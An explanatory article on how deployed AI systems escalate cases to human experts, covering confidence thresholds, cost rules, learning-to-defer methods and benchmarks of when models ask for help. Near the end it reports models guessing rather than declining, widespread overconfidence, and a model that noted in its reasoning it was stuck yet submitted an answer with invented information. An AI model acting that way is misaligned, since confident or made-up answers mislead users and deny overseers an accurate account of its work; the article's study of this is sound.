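# Human expert escalation in deployed AI systems: how it works and how reliable it is

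## What does an expert in the loop do?

In human expert escalation, an AI system handles most queries itself and passes the rest to an expert, a person with the knowledge and authority to decide the case. Online shops, content-moderation firms and driverless-taxi companies use some version of it, and researchers have designed others for medicine. The machine-learning literature calls it deferral. Elsewhere people usually use a much vaguer term, "human in the loop".

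AI systems send only some cases to experts, mostly because of volume. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Performance Predictors* that in content moderation, the choice between trusting the model and calling a reviewer recurs billions of times a day. Having experts check every answer would cancel the saving from using a model, so catching errors depends largely on which small share of cases reaches an expert and what the expert can do with them.

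### One query, start to finish

An illustration in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed message format for people and AI agents who work together, includes most of the steps. A company of five hundred people runs a bot that answers staff questions about benefits, IT and expenses, and handles roughly seventy per cent of them adequately. An employee asks it about parental leave for an adoption.

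After the bot drafts an answer, many systems also compute a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the draft is right. One method is to run the same question through the model several times and count how many of the answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement as the main example in its model of an expert queue. Other methods use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output, or ask the model for a confidence estimate. All of these are indirect evidence, since a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

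Next, a trigger fires or fails to fire. The obvious trigger is low confidence, which sends a case to a person when the AI's confidence falls below an escalation threshold. Many other triggers have nothing to do with confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering) escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* adds repeated failure, such as when the agent still has not understood a customer after several attempts. A user may also ask for a human, and a topic rule can send whole categories of question straight to staff before the AI writes anything.

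A system may send a high-stakes case to an expert even when its confidence is high. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a healthcare design in which AI agents check one another's work, a case can go to a clinician although the agents report confidence above 0.90, typically because the system rates the risk as high or critical. Such a rule reflects a judgment that a person should make the decision even if the AI's answer is probably right.

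The parental-leave question trips the confidence trigger because the policy document does not mention adoption explicitly, so the case waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation by this pause, in which the agent stops work and the case stays pending until a higher authority responds. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens if no response comes. The HR question has a deadline and a default, "needs case-by-case", which applies if nobody replies. A car in traffic cannot wait as long. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven driverless-vehicle companies, several of the companies design their vehicles to stop safely, usually at the side of the road, when they cannot reach a remote operator in time.

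An expert who picks up a case rarely sees all of its context. The HR partner gets a three-sentence message and three possible replies. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, gives its remote staff live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and lets them rewind (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's staff see far more than the HR partner, but in both cases the system and its designers chose what to show. If the bot overlooked a clause about adoption elsewhere in the handbook, the HR partner couldn't tell from the message.

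She can then confirm the draft or override it by replacing the AI's answer with another. The HR partner taps "yes, same", which takes her thirty seconds. Some systems offer more options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the cases in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), offer a plain confirmation for simple approvals and a "return of control" for when the person needs to change details or supply missing facts before the agent proceeds.

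The last step is to save the expert's answer so the system can reuse it. This step is optional, and organisations often skip it. In the CHAP example, the partner's reply would go into the bot's store of policy answers. If she only emails it to the employee, the process starts again the next time somebody asks the same question.

### Four arrangements with one name

People can mean quite different things by "human in the loop" because the phrase comes from several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training.

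*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no output appears, but if the system carries on, they are at most a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it.

When a system escalates only selected cases, an expert must approve the answers to those few queries, and nobody checks the rest. The system, or a rule someone wrote for it, selects the cases, so even an expert with perfect judgment can't correct a wrong answer that wasn't escalated.

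Approval of every action puts a gate everywhere. The agent issues an approval prompt, a request for permission, before it sends the invitation or deletes the file, whether or not it has any sign of a problem. On paper this catches everything. In practice a single task can generate dozens of prompts, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) concedes that users sometimes tune them out. The company's coding tool now also lets users approve a whole plan in advance. Baum and Laux are blunter about routine sign-off: a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgment is a necessary part of the process and still does not oversee it. (How far people slide into accepting a machine's output in place of checking the evidence, a tendency known as automation bias, is a question for experiments.)

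Live monitoring makes the person a switch. The AI works, someone watches, and that someone can take over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a version of this on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba gave its AI only chats about standardised issues, under ten per cent of the total, and assigned each one to a worker who could step in at any point and finish the conversation. Because workers could not watch everything, software watched too, and it escalated chats that looked likely to fail. Of 11,069 chats that the AI handled under supervision:

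- the software escalated 44.1% because the customer's problem exceeded what the AI could do;
- it escalated another 8.6% because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer;
- workers stepped in on their own initiative in 12.3%;
- the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

About four in five takeovers began with an alert from the software. Most takeovers were therefore escalations of selected cases, although the arrangement looks like live monitoring on an organisation chart.

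When experts review an AI system's answers after users have received them, their feedback can only improve later answers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, describes a study in which tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. Reviewers can also check answers that seemed fine. In a random audit, they review a random sample of the answers that the system did not escalate, which can reveal errors that no trigger would have flagged.

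One product can use several of these at once. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, treats the degree of autonomy as a setting that operators adjust for each task and tool. An AI office assistant might read a calendar without asking, ask before it sends an invitation, and keep a log for someone to review later.

### Answering, rescuing, teaching

The person who receives an escalated case may be doing any of three jobs, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the others.

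An expert's simplest task is to supply a piece of information that the system lacks so that it can continue. Waymo's remote staff work this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not continuously monitor any vehicle, but answer specific questions from the car with advice that its software can reject. This allows about 70 people on duty to serve a fleet of 3,000. Other companies give operators more control. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Advice can also determine what a car does, even when the software is free to ignore it. The office's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

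Rescuing means taking over an interaction that has started to fail. The Taobao worker who steps into a chat may face a customer already irritated by several useless replies, so the correct answer to the original question may no longer be enough. She has to work out what has happened, repair what went wrong, and then solve the problem.

An expert teaches the system when her decision changes what it does later, and she may not notice that she is doing it. When Vigil, the support agent in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), fails to answer a customer, it follows the customer's conversation with a human analyst, extracts the analyst's solution, and stores it for similar questions. The method in *Learning on the Job* (2026) compresses a conversation into one sentence of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". But an answer that is right for one case can be wrong as a general rule. "Yes,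 same" settles one employee's question about leave. If the system stores that answer as a rule, it will also apply it to the next person, who is adopting a teenage stepchild, a case the HR partner may not have considered in the thirty seconds she spent answering.

### Missed and needless escalations

Selection goes wrong when a wrong AI answer never goes to an expert (a missed escalation) or a right one does (a needless escalation). In the cost table that Bachar and colleagues use for moderation, the cost of a missed escalation is the cost of the error, and the cost of a needless one is the reviewer's time.

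Missed escalations are harder to detect than needless ones. An expert who opens a case and finds a correct draft knows immediately that the escalation was needless. But when the system fails to escalate a case that needed an expert, the case looks like a success unless a user complains or someone finds the error in a random audit.

Escalation depends heavily on calibration, which is the match between a system's confidence and its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) explains how consistent bias affects escalation. An overconfident system clears the confidence threshold too easily, so it misses escalations by keeping cases it should pass on. An underconfident system hands over work it could have done.

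Besides being well calibrated, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones to be useful for choosing which answers to escalate. A system that is right 92% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 92% is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

Some needless escalations are acceptable. If a calibrated system escalates ten cases in which it is 60% confident of its answer, about six of those answers will turn out to be right, but escalating them may still have been sensible. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do compared with how much expert time a review takes.

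### A worked example

Suppose an AI system receives 10,000 queries and gets 800 of them wrong. It escalates 1,000 of the queries, including 480 of the 800 it got wrong.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the user | 8,680 | 320 (missed) | 9,000 |
| Goes to an expert | 520 (needless) | 480 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The experts are wrong on 10% of the cases they receive, which adds 100 errors to the 320 that nobody caught. The total is 420 errors, a rate of 4.2% instead of 8%.

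If the experts' mistakes fall evenly across the cases, about 48 of the 100 are AI errors they failed to fix, and about 52 are correct answers they changed to wrong ones. Formal models often leave out expert mistakes. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, experts are always right. That assumption would reduce the total here to 320.

Three quantities decide the result, and changing any of them can undo most of the gain.

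The biggest factor is which cases the system sends to experts. If it had picked its 1,000 cases at random, they would have contained about 80 errors instead of 480. The other 720 errors would have reached users, and the experts would have made their 100 errors. The total would have been 820, slightly more than the 800 with no experts.

The result also depends on how accurate the experts are on the escalated queries. The AI is wrong on 48% of the queries it escalates here and on under 4% of the rest. If the escalated queries are also hard for people, an expert's record on ordinary questions is a poor guide to their accuracy on these. If the experts get 30% of them wrong, the final number of errors rises to 620. At 48%, they make as many mistakes as the AI would have made, and escalation does not reduce the total.

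Finally, the expert needs time. Say the staff can review only 600 of the 1,000 cases, a typical mix, and the AI's drafts for the other 400 go out unchecked. Those 400 drafts contain about 192 errors, and the total rises to 572. Needless escalations do the most harm when the expert's time is short. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that every question competes for the same person's attention, so one that the agent could have answered itself may delay another that only the person can answer.

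## How should a system decide which queries to escalate?

The simplest rule compares the cost of an expert's review, c_l, with the cost of letting a wrong answer through, c_w. Suppose for now that the expert is always right and that the AI's confidence, p, is accurate. If the AI answers alone, it will be wrong a fraction 1 − p of the time, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating costs c_l whatever the AI would have said. Escalation is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

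**escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w**

If a review costs 2 and an error costs 20, the system should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − 2/20, or 90%. The expected cost of answering is 1 at 95% confidence, which is less than the cost of a review, but it rises to 4 at 80% confidence, which is more.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only this threshold minimises the expected cost when confidence is perfectly calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. It is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 98% if it costs fifty times as much.

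The theorem assumes that both costs are known and fixed, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. Bachar and colleagues priced a review in content moderation at the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and an error at the revenue lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. This made a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. (It also left out any harm to the people who see the content, which would have made errors dearer and raised the threshold.)

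The formula gives a threshold of 36% for a ratio of 0.64. But Bachar and colleagues chose their threshold by testing many values on labelled cases, and the best was consistently near 50%. The difference arises partly because their cost function penalizes missed errors and also rewards caught ones, which effectively counts each error twice. With that function, the ideal threshold would be 68%. The best value in practice matched neither figure, so their confidence score was probably not an exact probability.

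Choosing the threshold on labelled cases is sensible when the confidence scores may not match actual accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for JEV, an AI judge that passes its doubtful items to a stronger model, GPT-6. The method picks the cheapest threshold that keeps accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV escalated 23% of items, and the pair scored 90.2% for a third of the fee of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 90.0%. The choice is less reliable with few labels. On one set of comparisons, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but with only about 100 labels the true loss could plausibly have been over four. A more cautious version of the method raised the threshold to 0.95, which lost no accuracy.

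### When the expert can be wrong

Now let the expert be right with probability q. Escalating costs the review plus the expected cost of the expert's own mistakes, c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. Comparing this with (1 − p) × c_w gives:

**escalate when p < q − c_l/c_w**

If a review still costs 2 and an error 20, but the expert is right 85% of the time, the confidence threshold below which the AI should escalate falls from 90% to 75%. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected cost of 4, while escalating has an expected cost of 5 (2 for the review and 3 for the expert's likely errors). The AI should therefore answer the case itself, though with a perfect expert it should escalate.

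The q in this rule is the expert's accuracy on the case at hand, not the expert's average accuracy. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same formula for a small AI model that can hand its work to a larger one, and tests this setup on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 81% of the tasks overall. It solved about 154 of the 160 tasks that the small model got right, but only 54 of the 97 that the small model failed.

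If q varies from case to case, the AI should sometimes escalate a more confident answer and keep a less confident one. Suppose it is 55% confident on a case where experts are right 60% of the time. The threshold for that case is 50%, so the AI should answer. On another case, the AI is 80% confident and experts are right 99% of the time. The threshold there is 89%, so the case should go to an expert. With a single threshold for all cases, the AI would handle at least one of these two wrongly.

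### What biased confidence costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem shows that a constant bias in a system's confidence shifts the real threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In the example with a perfect expert and a 90% threshold, a system overconfident by 10 points keeps every case whose true chance of being right is above 80%, while a system underconfident by 10 points escalates everything.

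Once someone has measured a constant bias, they can cancel it by moving the threshold by the same amount. If the bias differs between kinds of case, no single threshold can correct it for all of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results with this method on satellite and other remote-sensing images.

Wrong answers that look exactly like right ones are a worse problem. Shaikh simulated them by giving some failing cases the signals of successful ones. With 30% of the failures disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because fewer cases showed signs of failure, and a manager who watched only that rate might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

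Shaikh also proves that, at the cost-minimising threshold, errors in the confidence estimate add an average cost per case of at most c_w multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true probability of being right. With an error cost c_w of 20 and an average gap of 5 percentage points, the added cost is at most 1 per case, or half the cost of a review. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the confidence estimate before they refine the escalation rule.

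### From rejecting to deferring

The rule of weighing the penalty for escalating against the penalty for an error is older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave pattern-recognition systems the option to reject an input they could not classify reliably. Chow's rule sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at a fixed value, c, and the system answers only if its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. If c is 0.2, the system has to determine whether its chance of being right is above 80%, but it makes no difference whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

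Chow's rule does not account for who handles the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added that person to the model and called the problem learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A rule based only on the system's confidence would pass these tumours to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the system should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased system should defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

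### Training the model and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and its escalation rule together. Their system loss is 1 when the final answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, whether the answer came from the model or the expert. The best rule under this loss defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the earlier rule with free reviews, and adding a fee for each review brings back the c_l/c_w term.

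The system loss, however, is very hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny adjustment usually changes none of the system's decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute whose value changes even with tiny adjustments. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the system loss.

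Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats "defer" as an extra answer, so the model divides its probability among the possible answers and "defer". For each case, training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer and, if the expert got the case right, on "defer" as well. Suppose the model's best answer has a 75% chance of being right and the expert has an 85% chance. At the optimum, the model gives 75/185, or 41%, to its best answer and 85/185, or 46%, to "defer", so it defers.

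Joint training also lets the model specialise where the expert is weak. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data falls into two groups, the expert is always right on the larger one, and the model can only draw one straight boundary. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If training takes the expert into account, the model can concentrate on the smaller group and defer the rest to the expert.

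In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 points of accuracy. The gain appeared only when training ignored every case the expert got right, because under the other settings the model was still fitted to the whole task. On a standard set of small photographs, with a much larger network, the average gain was about one point, but it grew to almost eight (70.1% against 62.3%) with only 2,000 training images. The experts in these tests were also simulated. On the photographs, they were perfect on some categories and guessed on the others, a much cleaner split than one would expect from people. Specialising seems to help mainly when the model is too small, or the data too scarce, to learn the whole task.

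Specialising also makes a model write poor drafts for the cases its expert handles well, which matters if the expert is away and the drafts are sent anyway.

A consistent surrogate can still train a model badly, particularly with several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the surrogate above, when extended to many experts, adds a reward for each expert who was right. A case that ten experts got right therefore has eleven times as much influence on training as a case that none did, although the model's own answer matters most when no expert is right. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) proposes rewarding only one correct expert per case. Montreuil and colleagues find that this lowers the other correct experts' scores, so a rare specialist may never get any cases. Their alternative estimates the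 model's answer and each expert's reliability separately and compares them only at the end. It did better than the additive surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images.

Joint training requires access to the model and a record of the expert's answers on many training cases. Companies that rent a language model often have neither. Bachar and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small second model to predict whether the language model's answer is right. The second model uses the probabilities behind the answer, the confidence the language model reports, and whether it answered "inconclusive". The language model can answer "inconclusive" for two reasons. If the evidence is unclear, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the moderation policy does not cover the case, someone should update the policy, or reviewers will keep receiving the same question.

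### Asking the expert for information

In every method described so far, either the AI or the expert decides the case. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, argue that this can waste some of the information the two have between them. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four diagnoses is right. The AI can derive one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from the patient's account of their medical history. Each fact alone narrows the four diagnoses to two, so the AI and the doctor are each right half the time, and so is any system that chooses between them. If the doctor instead tells the AI what the patient said, the AI has both facts and is always right.

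The example depends on the doctor not seeing the vital signs. A doctor who had both the vital signs and the history would also be right every time, so handing over the case would work perfectly. The argument therefore applies most where experts cannot see or interpret the information the AI uses. This is fairly common, since many systems pass along little context with a case.

Pugnana and colleagues also tested the idea on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. When the simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, combining that answer with the AI's analysis did no better than handing the case over to the expert. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, the combination was up to about five points more accurate than handing over. Two details weaken this result. The probabilities were the shares of physicians who had reported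 each condition, so the AI received several doctors' opinions while the handover method got one simulated reading. The system was also barely selective when it achieved the five-point gain, since it consulted the expert on 90% of the images.

Answering a question can still take an expert much less effort than taking over the task. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and wants to cancel one, but hasn't made clear which. The agent sends a person a short question with a fixed set of replies, then finishes the task itself, so the person never has to read the whole conversation.

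A system can also give the expert information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose both an expert and what extra material to buy for that expert, with a fee for each. The same document may correct one expert's mistake and add nothing for another, so it can make an otherwise poor choice of expert the best one.

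### Escalating part-way through an answer

Most systems decide whether to escalate before the AI starts or after it finishes. Shaikh studies a third option, in which the system keeps estimating its chance of success while it writes and stops when the estimate drops too low. The system then escalates to a stronger AI model, not to a person.

The estimate starts from the small model's usual success rate. Each new piece of text brings evidence of difficulty, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. In Shaikh's theory, the system converts each piece of evidence into a score for or against success and adds it to a running total. The method is Bayesian because it updates a prior probability as evidence arrives. One high-uncertainty word changes the estimate only a little, but a long run of them can trigger a handover.

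In the programming test, Shaikh used a simpler version with a fixed threshold and an estimate fitted to running averages of the signals. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. The total text generated was about the same as when the small model worked alone, because abandoning answers that seemed likely to fail saved as much text as the larger model added. However, this measure counts a word from either model equally, and the larger model has more than four times as many parameters, so the real saving must be smaller.

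A system that escalates to a human expert has less reason to stop early, because a few more seconds of AI writing matter little compared with a person's time. The estimated chance of success also becomes more reliable as the answer proceeds. On the programming tasks, it was barely better than a coin flip at telling successes from failures at the start, and it was most accurate at the end. Shaikh's simulation also supports waiting. When writing used few resources compared with escalating, the best policy escalated before the end only if the estimated chance of success fell below 2% to 8%, and otherwise applied a 75% threshold to the finished answer. An agent that takes actions may still have to stop early, before a step that nobody can undo.

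### Rules that do not rely on confidence

The same cost comparison often supports a fixed rule that sends a whole category of cases to an expert, even when that rule looks crude next to a learned one. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 tax questions and gets 97% of them right, but nobody can tell which 30 answers are wrong. Reviewing every answer costs 2 each, or 2,000 in total. If each error costs 20, the 30 errors cost 600 and the rule is wasteful. At 100 per error, they cost 3,000, and sending every question to a reliable expert is the better policy.

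Fixed rules are most useful where errors are very expensive. If an error costs a thousand times as much as a review, the confidence threshold is 99.9%. Checking whether a system that reports 99.9% confidence is right that often, rather than 99.5% of the time, takes thousands of labelled answers of the same kind. Few organisations have that many for their rarest and most serious cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that language models left to make the choice themselves depart widely from the cost rule, each in its own way. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above a set amount, avoids both problems.

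Some escalations happen because policies conflict or the agent has reached the limit of its authority, and have little to do with whether its answer is right. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* lets an agent give either as its reason for stopping. For example, an agent may be certain that a customer deserves a refund but have no authority to grant it.

A fixed rule treats every case in a category alike, so it sends experts many easy questions and misses hard ones that fall outside its list. It also depends on cases being sorted correctly. If an AI does the sorting, a confident mistake about the topic gets past the rule, just as a confident wrong answer gets past a confidence threshold.

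A learned rule can pick out the hard cases within a category, but it needs labelled examples and goes out of date when the experts or the queries change. If the system keeps its confidence estimate separate from its escalation threshold, the operator can adjust the threshold when wages rise or a backlog delays reviews, without retraining anything.

Systems can use both risk and uncertainty to decide when to escalate. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives each software tool a fixed risk score. An AI judge lists the tools a task needs, adds up their risk scores and estimates its own uncertainty. If either the total risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit, the task goes to a human security officer. A risky task therefore reaches a person even when the judge's estimated uncertainty is low, provided the judge has listed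 the right tools.

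## Do current AI models know when to ask for help?

In many agents, a language model has a tool for sending questions to a person and decides when to use it, with no separate confidence score or fixed escalation rule. The model then has to judge how likely its own answer is to be right and notice when its instructions leave out something that only a person can supply. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

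### Acting on an answer or escalating it

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict decisions that people had already made, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied these hints to see how the escalation rate changed with the reliability of a prediction. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

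The table lists these thresholds. The last column shows the ratio of error cost to review cost that would make each threshold the best choice, calculated from the earlier rule that the best threshold is 1 − c_l/c_w.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
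| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most of its predictions even if they were certain to be right.

The models were not told what an error or a review cost in these runs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a company that lets a model decide when to escalate gets that model's threshold, whatever the company's own costs are. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini, its system would go from treating an error as eleven times as costly as a review to treating it as about twice as costly. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution, since the larger model is less cautious in this GPT-5 pair but more cautious in the Qwen family.

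The researchers also estimated each model's confidence. They removed the hint, measured how often the model escalated, and found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with the hint. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The individual figures are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

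Models made better decisions about when to escalate when they were told how bad a wrong answer was and had room to reason. They were told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. This information alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%, and extended reasoning alone did not raise it at all, but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. The reasoning runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

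Training worked even better, as long as the hint was provided. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that applied the cost rule, step by step, to the accuracy given in the hint. The trained model was right almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

Without the hint, its accuracy fell to about 84%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it was only 48% to 68%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85% and usually too high. At a cost ratio of 50, the invented figure does little harm because any figure below 98% leads to escalation. The training had taught the model to use a confidence estimate but not to form one, and real queries rarely come with an accuracy figure.

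All eight of these models are now well behind the frontier, but some of the strongest current models also guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

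A model with a high guessing rate can still make few errors if it knows most of the answers. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gives 59 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. One that knows 60% and guesses on 11% of the rest gives slightly fewer, 44. But the second model declines 356 questions, which a system could send to an expert, while the first declines only 41.

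### Noticing what the instructions leave out

An agent that is capable of a task can still fail because nobody told it a necessary detail. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. The benchmark, built at the data and testing company Scale AI, has 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the instructions and working materials, usually three to five per task. Some gaps are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

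The agent can ask about a gap through a tool called ask_human, which simulates a well-informed colleague. The tool uses a language model to compare the question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

Agents usually have to start work before they can see what is missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given every detail.

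They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, so it falls with needless escalations. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, so it falls with missed ones. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which address a different gap each. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The researchers chose the harmonic mean so that an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. An ordinary average would have given this agent 44%.

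However, Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much worse a failed task is than an extra question. Suppose one agent asks 20 questions and covers all five gaps, while another asks four and covers three. The first scores 40% and the second scores 67%, even though the second will fail the task because two gaps are still open. The first agent is more useful whenever a failed task is worse than 16 extra questions.

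### From spring to December 2026

The table gives the paper's results from spring 2026. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds in at least one of three runs (pass@3).

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
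| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software changes** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, though these tasks have four gaps on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per task, but most were too broad or off target. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. It did this in eight of the 20 database failures in which it could use ask_human and pursued the wrong goal or invented information. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can detect a problem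 and still not escalate it.

The drop in tasks solved exaggerates how often agents fail to ask for help, because an agent has to ask about every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it would ask about all four in a single run only 14% of the time. It would do so in at least one of three runs about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% of tasks it solved.

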